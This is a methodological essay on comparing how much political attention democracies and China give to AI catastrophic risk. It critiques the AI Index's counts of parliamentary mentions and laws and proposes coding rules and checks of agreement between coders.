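# Comparing political attention to AI catastrophic risk across democracies and one-party states

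## Political attention and where four systems show it

Political attention is the share of a government's limited time, agenda space and official text that goes to an issue. Political scientists usually measure it by counting things like the hearings a legislature held on nuclear power or the statements ministers made about housing. The same approach can cover AI catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass harm or lasting loss of human control from advanced artificial intelligence, including its use to make weapons capable of mass casualties. The term doesn't include job losses or biased hiring software. Comparing countries is harder than counting within one, because political attention shows up in different places in different systems. The US Congress holds public hearings, British ministers make statements to Parliament, the institutions of the European Union negotiate partly in private,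 and the Chinese Communist Party signals its priorities through leadership meetings and ranked documents.

### Why attention is worth counting

No political system can attend to every issue all the time, as Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones (2006) observe in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*. Committees and ministries can handle many matters in parallel as long as each stays routine. But to reach a decision, a government has to narrow down to one issue at a time while the others wait. Lewallen (2024) calls this narrowing the "serial shift" in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*.

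In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) conclude from this scarcity that attending to a problem prioritizes it, sometimes without anyone intending to rank it. They describe a crowding effect, in which a warning of a given strength may lead to action when the agenda is fairly empty but not when it is full. A low count for AI risk in some parliament could therefore reflect a war or a budget crisis that year rather than members' judgment that the risk is small.

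Most of this theory grew out of research on the United States, but there is some evidence that it also applies to China. In *The Rhythm of Government*, Yang and Zhou (2024) examined 2,840 executive meetings of China's central and provincial governments and found that the central government's attention was about as concentrated as in Britain or Australia. They also found that attention passes from the central government to the provinces. Each additional central mention of a policy area was associated with roughly 1.9 percent more provincial mentions. The study covered government meetings, and the Party bodies that rank above the government may distribute their attention differently.

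Political attention to a risk includes speeches that dismiss it, so a tally of speeches doesn't measure concern or support for action. Jones and Baumgartner open their book with a speech that Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma, who chaired the Senate's environment committee, gave on July 28, 2003. He spent about two hours of the Senate's time arguing that catastrophic global warming was a hoax. A tally of Senate speeches on climate change rightly counts his speech the same as a plea for a carbon tax, because both used Senate time on the subject. A speech dismissing AI takeover as science fiction would likewise count as attention to AI risk.

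Baumgartner and colleagues conclude from empirical work that serious policy change becomes more likely when a government pays more attention to an issue. They reject an earlier view among political scientists that leaders gave a lot of attention to issues they meant to do nothing about, as a symbol for the public. Change is still not certain when attention rises, and policy can also change gradually with hardly any attention, because the officials, committees and interest groups who run a field keep making small adjustments out of public view.

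Spending needs to be measured separately from debate, because a government could double the budget of an AI safety institute without debating it, or debate AI safety for a year without funding anything. Agenda researchers measure spending by calculating the percentage change in each budget category from one year to the next. They typically find many tiny changes and a few enormous ones.

### Why someone would want a global figure

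People choosing which problem to work on often ask how neglected it is, meaning how few resources already go to it. They use neglectedness to estimate how much additional work would achieve, reasoning that each of the first few researchers in a field usually accomplishes more than the thousandth. Governments can commit money, staff and legal force on a scale few others can match, so their attention is indirect evidence of what a problem already receives or soon will.

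The figure has to be global because a misused or uncontrolled system in one country can injure people in all of them, and work done in one capital may make up for neglect in another. Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to pay for policy research in Brussels or for exchanges with officials in Beijing. China's leaders do not use their legislature to discuss such risks. If the foundation's staff go by parliamentary transcripts alone, as they might after reading the worldwide counts of AI mentions in Stanford University's AI Index, China may appear to pay almost no attention, and they could wrongly conclude that its government has not noticed the problem. An overcount would mislead them in the other direction, by persuading them that Beijing has the problem under control.

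Measuring political attention to a problem cannot show how severe the problem is. Jones and Baumgartner stress that governments do not respond to signals in proportion to their severity, and that they overreact to some vague signals and ignore clear ones.

### How the four systems decide

In the United States, no single body controls the agenda. The president proposes laws and issues executive orders, the leaders of the House and Senate largely decide which bills reach a vote, and committee chairs decide what their committees will hear. Congress writes its own legislation and can enact it over a presidential veto if two-thirds of each chamber agree. Specialized committees gather much of the information and, as Jones and Baumgartner describe, make recommendations to the full chamber, which gives them some deference. Congress publishes its floor debates and holds most of its hearings in public,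 while deliberation inside the White House mostly stays private.

The British government is drawn from Parliament and normally has a majority in the House of Commons. It controls most of the Commons' timetable and introduces nearly all the important bills that become law. MPs can amend or reject those bills and can bring a government down, but parties in European parliamentary systems tend to vote together more than American parties do, and a government with a solid majority usually wins its votes. Backbenchers (MPs with no government or opposition leadership post) seldom pass a law that ministers oppose. Select committees choose their own inquiries and question ministers in public. The government normally replies to their reports but need not follow them. Hansard, Parliament's official report, publishes near-verbatim debates and ministers' written statements and answers, but Cabinet discussions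 remain confidential for decades.

In the European Union, the European Council, made up of the heads of state or government of the member countries, sets the general direction. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an almost exclusive right to propose laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then amend the proposal, and for most laws both must approve the same text. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot compel one. Parliament's plenary debates and votes are public, as are the Commission's proposals, but much of the bargaining takes place in the Council's working groups and in trilogues, which are closed negotiations on a law's text among Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

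China, like Vietnam, is a one-party state, meaning that one party holds power by law or in practice and makes the main decisions inside its own bodies. The combined system of Chinese Communist Party and government bodies, in which the Party ranks higher, is usually called the party-state. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Political System in Charts* (2021) places the Politburo Standing Committee, whose seven members include General Secretary Xi Jinping, at the top, followed by the full Politburo of about two dozen members. State institutions report to Party bodies, and the Party groups inside the major institutions report to the Standing Committee every year. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Glossary* of Party terms, the Standing Committee's agendas seldom become public, but the Party often publicizes the subjects of Politburo meetings with some fanfare.

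China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), is by law the highest organ of state power. It meets in full once a year, typically in March for around ten days. It has never voted down an item on its agenda, though its delegates' discussions do lead to limited changes in the documents before them. Its Standing Committee, which is separate from the Politburo's, passes most national laws in sessions of a few days every other month. NPC Observer's *FAQs*, a guide from a website that follows the legislature, describes this committee as less of a rubber stamp than the full NPC. One bill failed there because it didn't get a majority, and the committee indefinitely shelved four others, most recently in 2017. But the committee is unlikely to deviate from anything the Party leadership has decided, according to the guide.

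On February 27, 2026, for example, the Politburo discussed the draft Five-Year Plan and the draft Government Work Report, before the government submitted either to the NPC. The meeting is listed in *二十届中央政治局会议*, the record of Politburo meetings on 人民网, the website of the Party newspaper *People's Daily*.

### Why one hearing does not equal one Politburo session

When the chair of a House subcommittee calls a hearing on whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon, witnesses testify and members ask questions, but nothing further has to happen. The members cannot make policy on their own, and any bill they favor still has to get through both chambers and past the president. Hearings are also plentiful. Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman recall in *The Comparative Agendas Project* that two researchers went through more than 6,500 of them for a 1993 book that traced attention to nuclear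 power, pesticides and other topics.

At a Politburo study session, China's top Party leaders hear an expert lecture on a chosen topic and the General Secretary gives a speech. The General Secretary picks the topic, and the Center for Strategic Translation says the choice serves partly to signal priorities to officials across the country. *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, a list on the newspaper site 人民网, shows five sessions for all of 2025, including one in April on the development and regulation of AI. The session of July 30, 2026, on modernizing the armed forces, was only the 27th since October 2022 in the series that CSIS, a Washington think tank, follows.

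Lower-level officials take notice of these sessions. In October 2019 Xi spoke at one on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. Two Chinese regulators cited the speech in their June 2021 guidance for the industry, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*. An ordinary subcommittee hearing gives the American bureaucracy no comparable instruction.

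A table that scores one hearing and one study session as a point each would badly understate the Chinese side. But the session is a lecture to the Politburo, not a decision. Day-to-day authority lies with the Politburo's Standing Committee, which met 14 times in 2020, according to a Party database that the Congressional Research Service warns may be incomplete. A session on AI in general also doesn't show how much of the discussion concerned catastrophe. CSIS writes only that study sessions "can signal" what the leadership considers important.

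The quantity of text also complicates the comparison. Jones and Baumgartner strongly suspect that pluralist systems, with many competing centers of power, produce more information than hierarchical ones. If they are right and much of that information ends up in public documents, the US government will produce more text to count than China's even when both care equally about an issue.

### Functional equivalence

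A comparison needs functionally equivalent records, meaning records that serve the same function in their own political systems. A record here is a countable series of documents or events, such as hearings, ministerial statements or study sessions. Looking alike is neither necessary nor sufficient for two records to be equivalent.

The idea came into comparative politics largely through survey research. Identical questions can measure different things in different countries. Whether people drive cars with catalytic converters, for instance, depends on national rules and subsidies as well as on how much they worry about pollution. In *Equivalence in Cross-National Research* (1966), Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune proposed keeping a core of identical questions and adding others specific to each country, as long as answers to the added questions correlated with answers to the core. Jan W. van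 Deth later edited a volume on the problem, *Comparative Politics: The Problem of Equivalence*, which covers topics including religious orientations, party organizations and the mass media.

Giovanni Sartori had meanwhile identified a related problem, which he called conceptual stretching. Once scholars began comparing political systems worldwide, they made their concepts fit every case by making them vaguer. For example, the House of Commons can bring down a government and the NPC has never rejected anything put before it, yet both are called legislatures, which can make their proceedings seem more comparable than they are.

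Matching documents by their function gives different pairs. The Government Work Report sets out the Chinese government's goals for the year. The premier presents it to the NPC each March, after the Politburo has discussed the draft. The closest British equivalent is probably the King's Speech, in which ministers announce their program for the coming session of Parliament, although the report is long and the speech takes only about ten minutes to read aloud.

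How well a hearing matches a study session depends on the question. Both put an expert in front of politicians, so they are tolerable counterparts for judging whether politicians have heard the evidence. For judging whether national leaders have told their officials to treat something as a priority, a hearing is the wrong counterpart, and a presidential executive order would come closer.

The Comparative Agendas Project, which grew out of the American work on hearings, provides part of what such comparisons require. It sorts records from different countries into one scheme of policy topics, so that "health" or "defense" means the same thing in each. The scheme makes topics comparable but does not establish how much weight a hearing should carry against a leadership meeting. When Yang and Zhou published their study in February 2024, the project covered more than twenty countries but had no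 data for China.

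## What happens when parliamentary mentions are counted worldwide

The best-known worldwide count of political attention to AI comes from the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) presents the results of a search of legislature websites in 75 countries and territories for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local languages, mostly in minutes and transcripts. The search counted each session once, however often the phrase came up, so an afternoon-long debate on AI counted the same as a session in which one member mentioned it while talking about hospital waiting lists.

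The 2024 total was 1,889 sessions, up 21.3 percent from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the 2016 figure. Spain led in 2024 with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. From 2016 to 2024, Spain had the most with 1,200, followed by the United Kingdom with 710 and Ireland with 659.

As a ranking of political attention to AI, these totals would place Ireland above the United States and China. Developers in those two countries account for about two-thirds of the AI model releases that the research group Epoch AI had recorded by 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Irish politicians may have talked about AI more often than American ones, but the counting method could not have ranked China above Ireland.

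### Why China could score at most nine

For China, Stanford HAI searched only the premier's Government Work Report because, according to a footnote in the 2025 appendix, the National People's Congress does not provide full proceedings of its annual meeting.

Because China has only one document a year and each session counts once, it could register at most one mention a year, or nine from 2016 to 2024. Spain's total of 1,200 is 133 times that maximum. In 2024 China could account for at most 1 of the 1,889 mentions worldwide, or about 0.05 percent. Politburo study sessions are not counted, so China's maximum would have been the same even if Xi Jinping had devoted every one of them to the danger of losing control of AI.

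The Chinese score also doesn't reflect changes in emphasis. The premier's report is counted once if the phrase appears at all, so a passing reference one year and a whole chapter on AI the next would score the same. The score could stay at 1 per year even if the government's interest in AI grew tenfold.

A world map in the 2025 edition makes the problem harder to see. It uses the same color for every country with 1 to 220 mentions in 2016–24, so China at its maximum of 9 would look the same as a country with 220. The map has a separate color for countries without available data, which would have described China's situation better.

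The footnote is also wrong that the premier's report is "the only public document released from the congressional meetings." NPC Observer (2024) lists many official documents from that year's session, including six main reports. One of the six is the NPC Standing Committee's report on its own work. Xinhua's *China releases reports on budgets, national economic and social development plans* (2024) describes two more, which the state news agency released in full two days after the session closed. NPC Observer's list from 2017 covers much the same range, and its archive page shows that the Standing Committee's reports are public for every year of the count.

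If the team had searched all six reports and given each one a point, China's maximum would have risen to 54, still less than a twentieth of Spain's total. If it had kept to one point per session, the maximum would have stayed at 9, because the full NPC holds only one session a year. None of the six reports comes from the Party's leadership bodies.

### The European Union is missing too

The 75 areas include 20 of the EU's 27 member states but not the EU itself. The European Parliament passed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, on March 13, 2024. Stanford HAI lists the vote among the year's major policy events in the same chapter, but the 1,889 mentions don't include the European Parliament debates that led up to it.

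The chapter's count of AI laws has the same gap, because it covers only laws that national legislatures passed. It therefore excludes the AI Act, which applies throughout the EU, but includes a Latvian amendment that makes political campaigns disclose AI-generated content in paid advertising. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), counted EU regulations separately and found 32 that mentioned AI in 2023, but the 2025 edition left that count out. Vietnam, the other one-party state that matters for this comparison, appears in the 2025 search for laws but not in the search for mentions.

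### Counting laws instead

China doesn't publish transcripts of its legislators' debates, but it does publish its laws, which could offer another basis for comparison. The AI Index has counted AI-related laws for years, and the table gives its totals for six countries in three successive editions. The 2024 edition listed only the 15 countries with the most laws. China and Japan were not among them, so each had three at most.

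| Country | 2024 edition (laws passed 2016–23) | 2025 edition (2016–24) | 2026 edition (2016–25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23 | 27 | 25 |
| South Korea | 11 | 13 | 17 |
| Russia | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Japan | 3 or fewer | 4 | 10 |
| China | 3 or fewer | 4 | 1 |

Each column covers all the years in the previous column plus one more. With a consistent counting method, a total could fall only if a country repealed laws, yet four of the six countries have lower totals in 2026 than in 2025. The totals for Russia and China each fell by three-quarters.

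Most of this probably comes from a change of source and definition. For the 2025 edition, the team searched the full text of laws in 116 areas for "artificial intelligence" and counted every law that contained the phrase. If legislators amended an older law to mention AI, the team counted it under the year of the amendment. The 2026 edition takes its figures from Digital Policy Alert, an outside database, and covers only G20 members. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes the new method, which starts with automated searches for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" and then uses an AI-based analysis of the legal texts and manual checks to identify the relevant laws.

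A search with more terms should find more laws, so the lower totals for Russia and China suggest that the later steps removed laws that mention AI only in passing, though the two sources may also differ in which kinds of legal act they include. Stanford HAI notes that the methodology has changed and the numbers may differ from the previous year's, but does not list the laws that are no longer counted.

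Russia shows that a count of AI laws can be a misleading measure of political attention. In the 2025 edition, Russia tied with Portugal for second place worldwide, behind the United States, and it passed more AI-related laws in 2024 than any other country. A year later, Stanford HAI gave Russia as an example of a country that had passed "very few, if any" AI-specific laws. Russian politicians probably didn't lose interest in AI in the meantime, and even if they had, that could not have undone laws from earlier years.

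The one Russian law that Stanford HAI describes in the 2025 edition sets rules for sharing anonymized personal data to support AI development in government, and restricts foreign access to sensitive datasets. It shows that Russian legislators were attending to AI, but they mainly wanted to build it and keep the data in the country. Many other laws in these counts have even less to do with AI. Two coders for Stanford HAI rated the 28 laws passed in 2023 and found only two that were fundamentally about AI. Another 18 had significant AI provisions, and the remaining eight mentioned AI in passing. Their example of a passing mention is an American spending law for 2019 that encouraged agencies to consider training workers for fields such as cybersecurity, energy and AI.

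Law counts also depend on how a country makes its rules. The US Congress puts many AI provisions into its annual defense act, which counts as one law. Members of Congress proposed 221 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed four, so a count of enacted laws leaves out most of their legislative work on AI. Belgium's total of 18 in the 2025 edition includes a royal decree that set up an advisory committee on AI, even though royal decrees are acts of the executive. The count excludes regulations, so China's total omits its 2023 rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media, which also came from the executive.

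### What the counts are good for

Such a count can help track one country over time, as long as the legislature keeps publishing the same records and researchers keep counting them the same way. Spain's figures seem to meet that condition. Its total for 2016–23 was 886 in the 2024 edition, and adding the 314 sessions of 2024 gives exactly the 1,200 in the 2025 edition. Spanish legislators mentioned AI in an average of 111 sessions a year from 2016 to 2023 and in nearly three times as many in 2024, which is good evidence that the subject was taking up more of their time.

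A similar series counts mentions of AI in US congressional committee reports. Stanford HAI found 136 mentions in the reports of the 2023–24 Congress, 83.8 percent more than in the previous Congress. The worldwide total is reasonable evidence that parliaments in general took up AI far more often in 2024 than in 2016, because the 2025 edition applies one counting rule to all nine years. These counts can't show how much China's attention to AI has grown, because its annual score can only be 0 or 1.

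The Index makes fairly modest claims for its mention count, describing it as "another barometer of legislative interest" and never as a measure of concern about catastrophe. It warns that public databases could not be found for every country and that large laws with several AI sections lead to undercounting. The 2026 edition adds that the number of laws does not measure significance, since one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. The Index still ranks countries by mentions without warning readers against comparing them, and it explains China's score only in the appendix.

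The 2026 edition has no worldwide count of mentions, and neither does Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a web page that summarizes the chapter. The chapter now measures congressional attention by counting witnesses at AI-related hearings, which covers only the United States. The 2024 mention counts are therefore the last in the series, and they predate much of the political debate about advanced AI.

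### Four faults to avoid in a new comparison

The most damaging error is to record missing data as a low score. The Index avoided this elsewhere in the same chapter. Its analysis of government AI contracts left out China and the EU as a whole because the data were lacking, and it called comparisons of public AI spending across countries "premature." It could also have marked China as unavailable in the count of parliamentary mentions, so that readers would know to look elsewhere.

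Unequal units are harder to spot because every entry in the 2025 count is labeled a "session." Spain scored 314 in 2024, a year with 262 weekdays, so its figure must include several meetings on some days, presumably committee meetings as well as full sittings. The NPC's whole annual session counts as one. The entries also refer to different kinds of bodies. Stanford HAI's link for Belgium's proceedings leads to the parliament of the Brussels region, while its link for Belgian laws leads to the national database. This may partly explain why Belgium, in the chapter's comparison of the two counts, doesn't fit the general tendency for countries that discuss AI more to pass more laws on it. The team also did not divide the mentions by the number of sessions each legislature held, so a parliament that meets often has more chances to score.

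The search term also covers far more than catastrophic risk. A search for "artificial intelligence" finds speeches about exam cheating and tax fraud as readily as speeches about engineered pandemics, and the team did not sort the results by subject. Sorting them into ordinary policy areas would not have isolated catastrophic risk either. Stanford HAI's coders sorted the laws in the 2024 edition using the US Congress's list of policy areas. The resulting categories include education, commerce, health, and armed forces and national security, and none of them separates a law about losing control of AI from a law about buying it for the army. Someone studying catastrophic risk would have to reread the texts with a narrower definition.

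Changing sources can create a trend where none exists. In the 2024 edition, the United Kingdom led the world with 1,490 mentions for 2016–23. In the 2025 edition, its total was 710, although the period was a year longer. The recount removed more than half of Britain's mentions and left Spain's total unchanged, though Stanford HAI describes the change of method as slight and the differences from earlier totals as minor. The 2024 edition doesn't state a rule of one count per session. Perhaps the team had already been counting Spain by session and Britain by something smaller, such as individual debates.

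A reader who took the 2023 figure from one edition and the 2024 figure from the next would see British mentions fall from 405 to at most 123, the count for third-placed Australia. Some of that drop may be real, since Parliament was dissolved for several weeks before the July 2024 election, but much of it must come from the recount. Making the same mistake with the worldwide totals turns a 21.3 percent rise into a 13 percent fall, from 2,175 to 1,889. Researchers who have to change their source can prevent this by counting at least one year both ways and publishing both results. Publishing the list of sessions or laws behind each total also lets others recount them under a different definition.

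## Deciding what counts as attention to catastrophic risk

Researchers who measure attention to AI catastrophic risk need written rules for classifying each passage they read. A workable scheme starts with three nested categories: any mention of AI, any mention of risk from AI, and any mention of catastrophic risk from AI. A minister's promise to teach schoolchildren about AI counts only in the first category. A concern about biased hiring software counts in the first two. A warning that AI could help someone make a nerve agent, or that people could permanently lose control of AI, counts in all three.

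### Why counting AI mentions isn't enough

Suppose a large parliament mentions AI in 1,000 passages, of which five concern catastrophic risk, and a small parliament mentions it in 100, of which ten do. Counting all mentions of AI makes the large parliament look ten times as attentive, but the small one has twice as many passages about catastrophic risk. Counting all mentions can also make trends misleading, since a new subsidy program for AI chips would produce hundreds of extra mentions without anyone discussing a danger.

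China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026–2030, mentions AI 30 times. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter article reviewing those mentions, describes a good deal of text on chips, computing infrastructure and the use of AI in industry, and some on managing risk. The plan's only specific examples of risk are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. A count of mentions would therefore give 30 for AI, fewer for AI risk, and zero for explicitly named catastrophic harms.

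The study also has to define what counts as AI risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, counts a passage only if the company recognizes that a risk linked to AI exists or is relevant. It leaves out descriptions of AI products, general phrases such as "privacy concerns" with no link to AI, and the views of outsiders such as shareholders. Most of these rules also suit governments, but a study of political attention has to count speakers who deny a risk. It should also count a committee report that repeats a witness's warning, since the committee chose to include it.

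Most AI risk topics come in mild and severe versions, so a list of topics is not enough to define catastrophic risk. The AI Risk Repository, a project at MIT, sorts AI risks into 24 types. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of those types more than a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes on current trends. If researchers counted every speech on those 18 types as attention to catastrophic risk, they would include many speeches about everyday problems. They need to record the severity of the harm separately from its type.

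### Words that mislead

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, that it can refer to extreme risks, to the cybersecurity of AI models, or to keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required *anquan* evaluations, but these rules were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' rights. English translators usually have to choose one meaning, so a researcher who classifies translated documents is relying on the translator's choice.

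For years, party leaders have said that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable." According to Sheehan, the context suggested that they mainly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, not whether the systems were technically safe. "Controllable" is especially ambiguous. Xi Jinping used it in two senses in an April 2025 speech to the Politburo, which Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) summarizes. He called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, meaning one that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Later, after warning about risks, he called for ensuring that AI itself is controllable. A search for 可控 ("controllable") would find both uses.

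The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. English speakers usually reserve "AGI" for a system that could match people at most intellectual work, and they often use the term when discussing catastrophe. The Chinese term doesn't necessarily have those associations, so the Five-Year Plan's call to explore paths toward 通用人工智能 counts as a mention of AI but not of AI risk.

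European officials often say "systemic risk," which in the EU's AI Act refers to large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. But the EU's Digital Services Act uses the same phrase for harms from very large online platforms, such as the spread of illegal content, and bank regulators use it for financial crises. Someone searching the European Parliament's debates for "systemic risk" would have to discard many speeches about social media and banks.

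In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Mentions of "AI safety" in Hansard could fall after that even if ministers kept talking about the same dangers. In the United States, the second Trump administration has avoided the word "safety," according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

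A larger change came on September 29, 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Some agencies still used "AI" in December. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, yet the White House now uses the term for things like a children's competition to explore the technology.

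Anyone tracking the US executive branch by keyword could therefore find two false trends in the same month. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" would drop and mentions of "super intelligence" would jump. A reader could wrongly conclude that agencies had lost interest in AI, or that they had begun to worry about machines smarter than people.

### Code the harm, not the keyword

Classifying passages by the harm they describe works in all four systems. Keywords are still useful for finding passages, provided the list is broad and includes local terms such as *anquan*, "systemic risk" and "SI." A reader then counts a passage as attention to catastrophic risk if it describes possible mass harm, including through weapons, or a lasting loss of human control.

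Coders also shouldn't categorize a passage by its heading alone. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked institute that tests AI models listed hazardous chemicals under "content security," alongside gambling and pornography. Rather than file this under censorship because of the heading, a coder should check whether the test involved chemicals that could kill many people or only ones that could poison a few.

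Some passages will remain unclear, and the coding sheet should have a "possibly catastrophic" category for them. Researchers can then publish a low count that excludes those passages and a high count that includes them. The phrase "AI must always remain under human control" could go in this category. Xi used similar words in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Sheehan links them to a central concern of AI safety researchers. But a speaker could also use the phrase to mean that a doctor should approve an AI's diagnosis.

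Surrounding text can help settle a doubtful case. In July 2024 a meeting of top Party leaders, the Third Plenum, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan notes that the call is in a passage on public safety, near disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while AI-generated content appears in a separate section. He concludes that the call concerned large-scale threats to the public. Commentary from the following weeks was less clear. An official explainer mentioned employment and privacy, while an article in *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology."

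Fairness between countries is one consideration in deciding how much context coders may use. If they interpret a Chinese clause with the help of several official commentaries but read a British minister's sentence on its own, the Chinese text has more chances to count as attention to catastrophic risk. A safer rule would let coders use the rest of the document for every country and have them code later commentary as separate passages.

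### Recording whether the speaker believes it

The coding sheet also needs an entry for direction, which records whether the speaker affirms the risk, dismisses it, or only mentions it. A committee that summarizes a witness's warning without comment has only mentioned it. President Trump's statements in the fall of 2026 are a good test of this entry, because his tone changed more than once in about eight weeks.

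Two of Trump's posts from September 14 count as attention to catastrophic risk, even though they dismiss it. In one, he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In the other, he ridiculed the idea of robots marching into cities and getting rid of everyone (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026).

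By November Trump was more accommodating. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, as long as regulation didn't put the United States far behind China. He was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he called the dangers manageable. That affirms that AI carries some risk but doesn't specify a catastrophe, so the interview belongs under "AI risk, affirmed."

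All of these statements show attention to AI risk, but only the September posts are clearly about catastrophic risk. If researchers counted catastrophic mentions without separating warnings from dismissals, Trump's attention would peak on the day he called the danger a hoax. If they excluded dismissals, he would score zero on these statements, even though he spent part of a day arguing about the subject in public.

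Views on regulation need a separate entry, because they don't follow reliably from views on the risk. Duster (2026) reports in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* that on September 13, the day before the hoax posts, Trump was not against some guardrails, though he complained of "negative forces" predicting things that he said wouldn't happen. In November he acknowledged some risk, but his position on guardrails was much the same.

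Researchers should report affirmations and dismissals side by side rather than subtract one from the other. If a parliament hears ten speeches affirming the risk and ten dismissing it, that is twenty speeches about the risk, but the net score would be zero, as if there had been none.

### Four passages, coded

The table applies these rules to one passage from each system.

| Passage | Harm described | Category | Direction |
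|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Trump's post of September 14, 2026 | AI takes over the world and destroys humanity | Catastrophic risk | Dismisses |
| United Kingdom: government announcement of the AI Security Institute's new name, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Catastrophic risk | Affirms |
| European Union: recital 110 of the AI Act, 2024 | Weapons of mass destruction, problems of control, self-replicating models, bias, disinformation | Catastrophic risk | Affirms |
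| China: Xi's speech to the Politburo, April 2025 | "Unprecedented risks and challenges," not specified | AI risk, possibly catastrophic | Affirms |

The British announcement counts as attention to catastrophic risk because it mentions weapons. Fraud is not a catastrophe in the sense used here, so a passage that mentioned only fraud would count only as attention to general AI risk. Coders should list every harm mentioned in a passage so that someone with a narrower definition can reclassify the passage later.

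Recitals explain the reasons for an EU law but don't impose duties. This one says that general-purpose models could pose systemic risks, with examples ranging from major accidents to discrimination. It also lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent," but attributes the need to watch for them to "international approaches." A strict coder might decide that the recital merely names the control risk. The direction entry should then apply to each harm separately.

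Xi's speech is the hardest of the four to code. He called for systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which suggests he had something serious in mind, but Xinhua's summary doesn't specify what. Most of it is about chips, data, talent and industry.

Cases like this show a weakness in coding by harm. Top-level Chinese documents are often general by design, which is sensible in a text meant to last five years, according to the newsletter article on the Five-Year Plan. A strict rule will therefore tend to undercount China's attention compared with that of a country whose politicians give specific examples, while a loose rule will attribute to China's leaders worries they may not have. Publishing both the low and the high count at least shows how much the result depends on the rule.

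### Checking that readers agree

Two people should code each passage independently, in its original language, before they discuss it. At least some coders need to be bilingual and to code documents from more than one country. Otherwise an English-speaking team and a Chinese-speaking team could each agree among themselves while applying different standards.

The percentage of passages on which two readers agree exaggerates their agreement when a category is rare. Suppose two readers code the same 100 passages and each marks ten as catastrophic. They both mark six of the same passages, each marks four others that the other reader rejects, and both reject the remaining 86. They agree on 92 passages, but two people who each marked ten at random would agree on about 82, because both would reject a given passage 81 percent of the time and both would mark it 1 percent of the time.

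Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that the readers could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis, recommends a value of at least 0.8 on his own similar statistic, and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. By that standard, these two readers need clearer rules or more training.

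Researchers should calculate the agreement statistic separately for each language and each category. The overall figure could be good even when agreement is poor on Chinese documents, if it is near-perfect on British debates, or when most of the agreement is on the easy question of whether a passage mentions AI at all.

For the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, researchers fluent in Chinese and English read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents line by line, mostly from 2023 or later, and coded 430 quotations for risks and approaches to governance. They flagged uncertain cases for the team, an editor checked samples, and two authors independently judged how much China and the United States overlapped on each topic. The team chose not to calculate formal agreement between coders, so readers can't tell how often two of them would have coded the same passage differently.

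Their closest category to catastrophic risk is "dangerous capabilities," which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, and models that act autonomously or copy themselves. They found moderate overlap between the countries, including some concern in China about AI evading human control, though this was discussed much more widely in the United States. These findings are useful evidence of what each country's documents contain but weaker evidence of government attention, because companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations and only 22 of the 189 American ones.

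### Language models as coders

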